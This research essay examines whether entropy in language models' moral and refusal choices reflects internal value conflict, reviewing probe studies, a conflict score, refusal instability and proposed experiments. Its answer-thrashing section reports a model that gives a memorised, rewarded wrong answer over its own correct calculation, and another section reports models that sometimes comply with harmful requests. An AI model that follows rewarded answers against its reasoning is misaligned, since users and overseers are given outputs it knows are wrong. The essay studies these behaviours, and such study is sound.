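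Entropy therefore helped to predict which verdicts were fragile, but this doesn't require internal conflict. Suppose a change to the story adds 1 to the logit of the less likely of two verdicts. The change reverses the decision if the other verdict led by 0.5 (an entropy of 0.96 bits), but not if it led by 4 (0.13 bits). Whether the decision reverses depends on the size of the lead, however much support each verdict has.

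*Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) reports that text with no moral relevance shifted some models' choices on the scenarios from Scherrer and colleagues' survey. The shifts followed no consistent pattern across models.

High entropy may also reflect disagreement among people. *Human-Alignment and Calibration of Inference-Time Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the entropy of models' choices on multiple-choice questions correlated strongly with how divided groups of people were. A model could produce this result by learning how often people give each answer. If half of the people in its training data would tell the truth and half would keep the secret, the model could match them by splitting its probability evenly between the two answers, without any competition between values inside the network.

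The prompt can also strengthen one side of a value conflict. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (Zhang, Xiao et al., 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on 12 pairs of opposing values. In one scenario, a government proposes total surveillance to prevent terrorism, and the prompt asks the model to argue as a security official, as a civil-rights activist or from no particular position. GPT-4o scored how strongly each response supported each value. In 93 of 100 combinations of model and value, support was highest when the role favoured the value, lower without a role and lowest when the role opposed it. These scores measure how strongly a response supported each value, not how much a model's choices varied across samples.

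### Looking for two values inside the network

Evidence of internal conflict has to come from the network itself. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained probes on three open base models with up to 7 billion parameters. Each probe learned to distinguish text about one moral concern, such as care, loyalty or authority, from neutral text, which gives a direction in the network's activations for that concern. More probes did the same for 15 kinds of dilemma in which two concerns conflict, such as a nurse breaking protocol to relieve a dying patient's pain.

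In the smallest model, the two concerns in each dilemma together explained only about 12% of the dilemma's direction, compared with 4% for concerns that were not involved. The two concerns contributed almost equally to that 12%. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the model represents moral tension itself, rather than a judgment it has already reached.

The evidence doesn't establish this. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges that much of the unexplained part probably reflects writing style, because the dilemmas were short narratives while the other texts were plain statements. We would also expect equal contributions from any text that mentions both care and authority. The models read about actions but did not choose between them, so the experiment can't show whether the two concerns favoured incompatible outputs.

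### A conflict score compared with entropy

*Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models* compares internal representations with actual choices. The researchers used ETHICS, a collection of moral scenarios grouped by ethical theory. They trained one probe on scenarios about deontology, which judges actions by rules and duties, and another on scenarios about utilitarianism, which judges them by their consequences. For a new scenario, the probes give probabilities p_d and p_u. Each has a confidence c = 2|p − 0.5|, which is 0 when p is 0.5 and 1 when p is 0 or 1. The conflict score is

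C = |p_d − p_u| × min(c_d, c_u)

If the probes output 0.9 and 0.1, the score is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If they output 0.9 and 0.55, the score is only 0.35 × 0.1 = 0.035, because the second output is close to 0.5.

The score doesn't always distinguish opposition from agreement, though. Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.75 are both above 0.5 and score 0.12, while 0.65 and 0.35 are on opposite sides of 0.5 and score only 0.09.

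The researchers selected scenarios whose conflict scores were in the top and bottom quarters. For each scenario, they sampled ten responses at a temperature of 1.2, recorded whether the model chose A or B, and calculated the entropy of the choices. The last column of the table shows the squared correlation, which is the share of the variation in entropy that the conflict score accounts for.

| Model | Scenarios | Correlation | 95% confidence interval | Variance explained |
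|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 62 | 0.362 | 0.12 to 0.56 | 13.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 200 | 0.290 | 0.16 to 0.41 | 8.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 62 | 0.317 | 0.07 to 0.53 | 10.0% |

The correlation is positive in all three models and unlikely to be due to chance, but it is weak. The score explains only 8% to 13% of the variation in entropy. For Llama, the confidence interval for this share runs from 0.5% to 28%.

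The share would probably be smaller across all scenarios, because leaving out the middle half of the scores makes the remaining ones more spread out, which raises the correlation. If the scores were normally distributed and the relation were linear, 13% in this sample would correspond to about 7.5% among all scenarios. This is only a rough estimate, because the scores were not normally distributed. For instance, nearly half of Llama's scenarios had a score of zero.

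Missing data are another problem. The researchers generated responses to 200 scenarios for each model, but only 62 had usable choices for Mistral and Llama. They report that fewer than 5% of responses lacked a clear choice, which is hard to reconcile with losing 138 scenarios. If the lost scenarios differed from the rest in conflict or entropy, the correlation could be too high or too low.

The correlation was lower in Llama than in Mistral, and the researchers suggest this may be because heavier training hides conflict in large models. But the correlation was lower still in the much smaller Qwen model, and the three confidence intervals overlap almost entirely.

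### Difficulty, wording and steering

Difficulty alone could produce the correlation. Suppose that the difficulty of a scenario correlates at 0.6 with the conflict score and at 0.6 with choice entropy, and that the conflict score and entropy have no other connection. They will still correlate at 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, almost exactly the figure for Mistral. A partial correlation removes the influence of a third variable z:

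r(xy without z) = (r_xy − r_xz r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

Here it would be zero. The researchers did not make this correction, and they say difficult or ambiguous scenarios may independently raise both measures.

They recommend controlling for the perplexity of the text, the logit margin and output uncertainty. Only perplexity, which measures how predictable the text is, seems suitable. When a model chooses between two options, the margin between their logits determines the entropy. If internal conflict raised entropy, it would do so by narrowing that margin, so controlling for the margin would hide the effect. A measure of difficulty that doesn't come from the model's output, such as human ratings, would avoid this.

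In one of two checks they ran after submitting the paper, the researchers reworded the scenarios without changing their meaning. The probes' predictions for the reworded scenarios correlated only weakly with those for the originals, so the probes had learned partly from the phrasing of the ETHICS collection. A high conflict score may therefore mean that a text shares some phrases with one set of scenarios and some with another.

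For the other check, they steered the network's activations along the directions the probes had found. This changed whether the model preferred option A or option B, without improving its ethical accuracy. If these directions carried the model's ethical reasoning, steering should have changed how well it judged the scenarios.

The prompts may help explain this result. The utilitarian prompts describe two situations and ask which is preferable, and the probe learned to predict whether option A was the more pleasant one. The deontological prompts give an excuse and a scenario and ask whether the scenario should occur. A high p_d (the excuse is acceptable) is therefore compatible with a low p_u (option B is more pleasant), because the two sets of prompts ask different questions.

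Each scenario also comes from one part of the collection, so at least one of the two probes has to judge a kind of text it wasn't trained on. In the same study, probes stayed very confident on unfamiliar kinds of scenario even when their accuracy was close to chance. Some of the confident disagreement that the conflict score detects may therefore be due to probe error.

### Requests that a model sometimes refuses

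Instruction-tuned models learn to do what users ask and to refuse harmful requests, and these aims can conflict when a request is borderline. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested whether refusals vary, using 876 harmful requests and four tuned models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 20 times, five at each of four temperatures. A language model labelled each response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the tested model, 18% to 28% of the requests got responses with different labels.

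Larsen measured stability by the share of responses with the most common label, not by entropy, but entropy can be calculated from some of the published counts. One request for a copyrighted passage led to 10 refusals, 7 partial answers and 3 full ones, an entropy of 1.44 bits out of a possible 1.58. A request for harmful instructions led to 3 refusals, 9 partial answers and 8 full ones, or 1.46 bits. These counts combine responses at four temperatures, so part of the entropy may come from differences between temperatures instead of uncertainty at any one of them.

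Labels varied much more at higher temperature. For Llama 3.1 8B, the five responses to a request received different labels for 5.1% of requests at a temperature of 0 and 23.6% at a temperature of 1. A model at temperature 0 always picks the most probable token, so the variation there must come from rounding differences in the hardware or from inconsistent labelling. Qwen2.5 7B had 81 requests with differing labels at a temperature of 0, and Larsen attributes at least nine of them to inconsistent labelling.

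The instability occurred mainly in certain subjects. For requests about copyrighted material, the most common label covered only 57% of responses on average, compared with 99% for requests about self-harm. Larsen suggests that responses vary where the boundaries of harm are unclear.

A model might refuse a request in some samples and answer it in others because of a conflict between following the request and refusing it. It might also have learned to do each about half the time from training data in which some example responses refused similar requests and others answered them. The counts fit both explanations. Consistent refusals don't rule out a conflict.

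### Answer thrashing

Conflict is easier to recognise when researchers know where both answers come from. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic describes "answer thrashing", in which the model alternated between two answers during training. In one example, the model repeatedly and correctly calculated the area of a triangle as 24, but then wrote that the answer was 48. It commented on the mistake several times before finally giving 48.

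The training data contained the wrong answer for this problem, so the model had received higher rewards for writing 48. Anthropic traced the output "48" to an internal feature that promotes this number and was already active while the model read the problem. A separate tool that describes activations in words produced the explanation that the standard answer was 48. The model therefore seems to have memorised 48 while its reasoning led to 24. This matches the definition of internal conflict better than disagreement between ethical probes does, because the two numbers are incompatible answers to the same question.

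Anthropic's account of the episode includes no entropy measurements, and the entropy can't be inferred from the text. The network might have given 48 a probability of 0.98 every time the model was about to state its answer, and given 24 the same probability every time it finished the calculation. The text would then alternate between the two numbers, even though the entropy at each of these points was only 0.14 bits. If most complete responses also ended in 48, answer entropy would be low too. The same transcript could also have been produced if the probabilities were close to even each time the model stated its answer, with an entropy near 1 bit.

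The system card also reports a score for "internal conflict", which it defines as evidence of tension between incompatible beliefs, drives or values. A version of Claude Opus 4.5 assigned this score after reading about 2,400 transcripts per model, and Opus 4.6 scored lower than Opus 4.5. The score measures conflict expressed in the text, so it could miss a conflict that the network resolves before writing anything, or count a fluent description of a dilemma as conflict.

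In the later system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic estimates that thrashing occurred in about 0.01% of training transcripts, around 70% less often than with Opus 4.6. The model also thrashed over variable names in code, so wrong training answers weren't always the cause, and memorised sequences of text may be enough to trigger it. The model usually recovered and gave the right output, but sometimes it gave up and returned an empty answer.

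### How a study could isolate conflict

None of these studies varied conflict while keeping everything else the same. A controlled experiment could do this in four steps:

1. Write scenarios with two opposing considerations and vary the strength of each separately. If telling the truth would hurt a friend, for example, one phrase can make the lie more or less serious and another can make the friend's loss larger or smaller. Versions with only one consideration show how much each affects the choice by itself, and versions with neither show how the model chooses when it has no reason to prefer either action.
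2. Keep the rest of the text identical and ask every question in several forms, with the options in both orders. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) separates a model's stance from biases towards a position, a word or a verdict, and the experiment needs the same separation. People who don't see the model's answers should rate how difficult each version is, so that the researchers can compare versions of equal difficulty.
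3. Calculate the choice probabilities from the token probabilities, at a fixed temperature, instead of estimating them from ten samples.
4. Use the one-sided versions to find the internal representation of each consideration, and check that it survives rewording. Then remove one representation at a time from the two-sided versions. Removing random directions of the same size shows how much any disturbance changes the choice.

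The first three steps test whether conflict raises entropy. With two options, entropy depends only on the probability of the leading one, so the test is whether stronger reasons on both sides bring the choice closer to even. If the reasons add to the logits, strengthening both sides by the same amount leaves entropy the same. If the probabilities are instead proportional to the strengths of the reasons, raising those strengths from 4 and 1 to 7 and 4 moves the split from 80/20 to 64/36 and raises entropy from 0.72 to 0.95 bits.

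The interventions in the last step test whether a conflict is present, regardless of the entropy. The table shows the effect of removing one side in the earlier example, where support for each side adds to that side's logit. Each cell gives the probability of action A and the entropy.

| Support for A and B | Before | Support for A removed | Support for B removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 50%, 1 bit | 2%, 0.13 bits | 98%, 0.13 bits |
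| 0 and 0 | 50%, 1 bit | 50%, 1 bit | 50%, 1 bit |
| 8 and 4 | 98%, 0.13 bits | 2%, 0.13 bits | over 99.9%, almost 0 |
| 4 and 0 | 98%, 0.13 bits | 50%, 1 bit | 98%, 0.13 bits |

If both sides have support, removing either one shifts the odds towards the other. The smaller of the two shifts, in logits, can therefore serve as a measure of conflict. It is 4 in the first and third rows and 0 in the others, so in these four cases it has no correlation with the original entropy. This measure might correlate with entropy in real scenarios. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3, researchers would need about 85 scenarios, and for a correlation of 0.1, about 780.

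Answer thrashing suggests a simpler version of the experiment. Researchers could train copies of a small model on arithmetic problems with wrong answers, varying how often each copy sees them to make the memorised answer stronger or weaker. They could separately strengthen the right answer by including more of the correct working in the prompt. They would know which answer the training and the prompt each favour, so they wouldn't need probes that infer ethical theories from text. They could then suppress the memorised answer inside the network and see whether the entropy changes.
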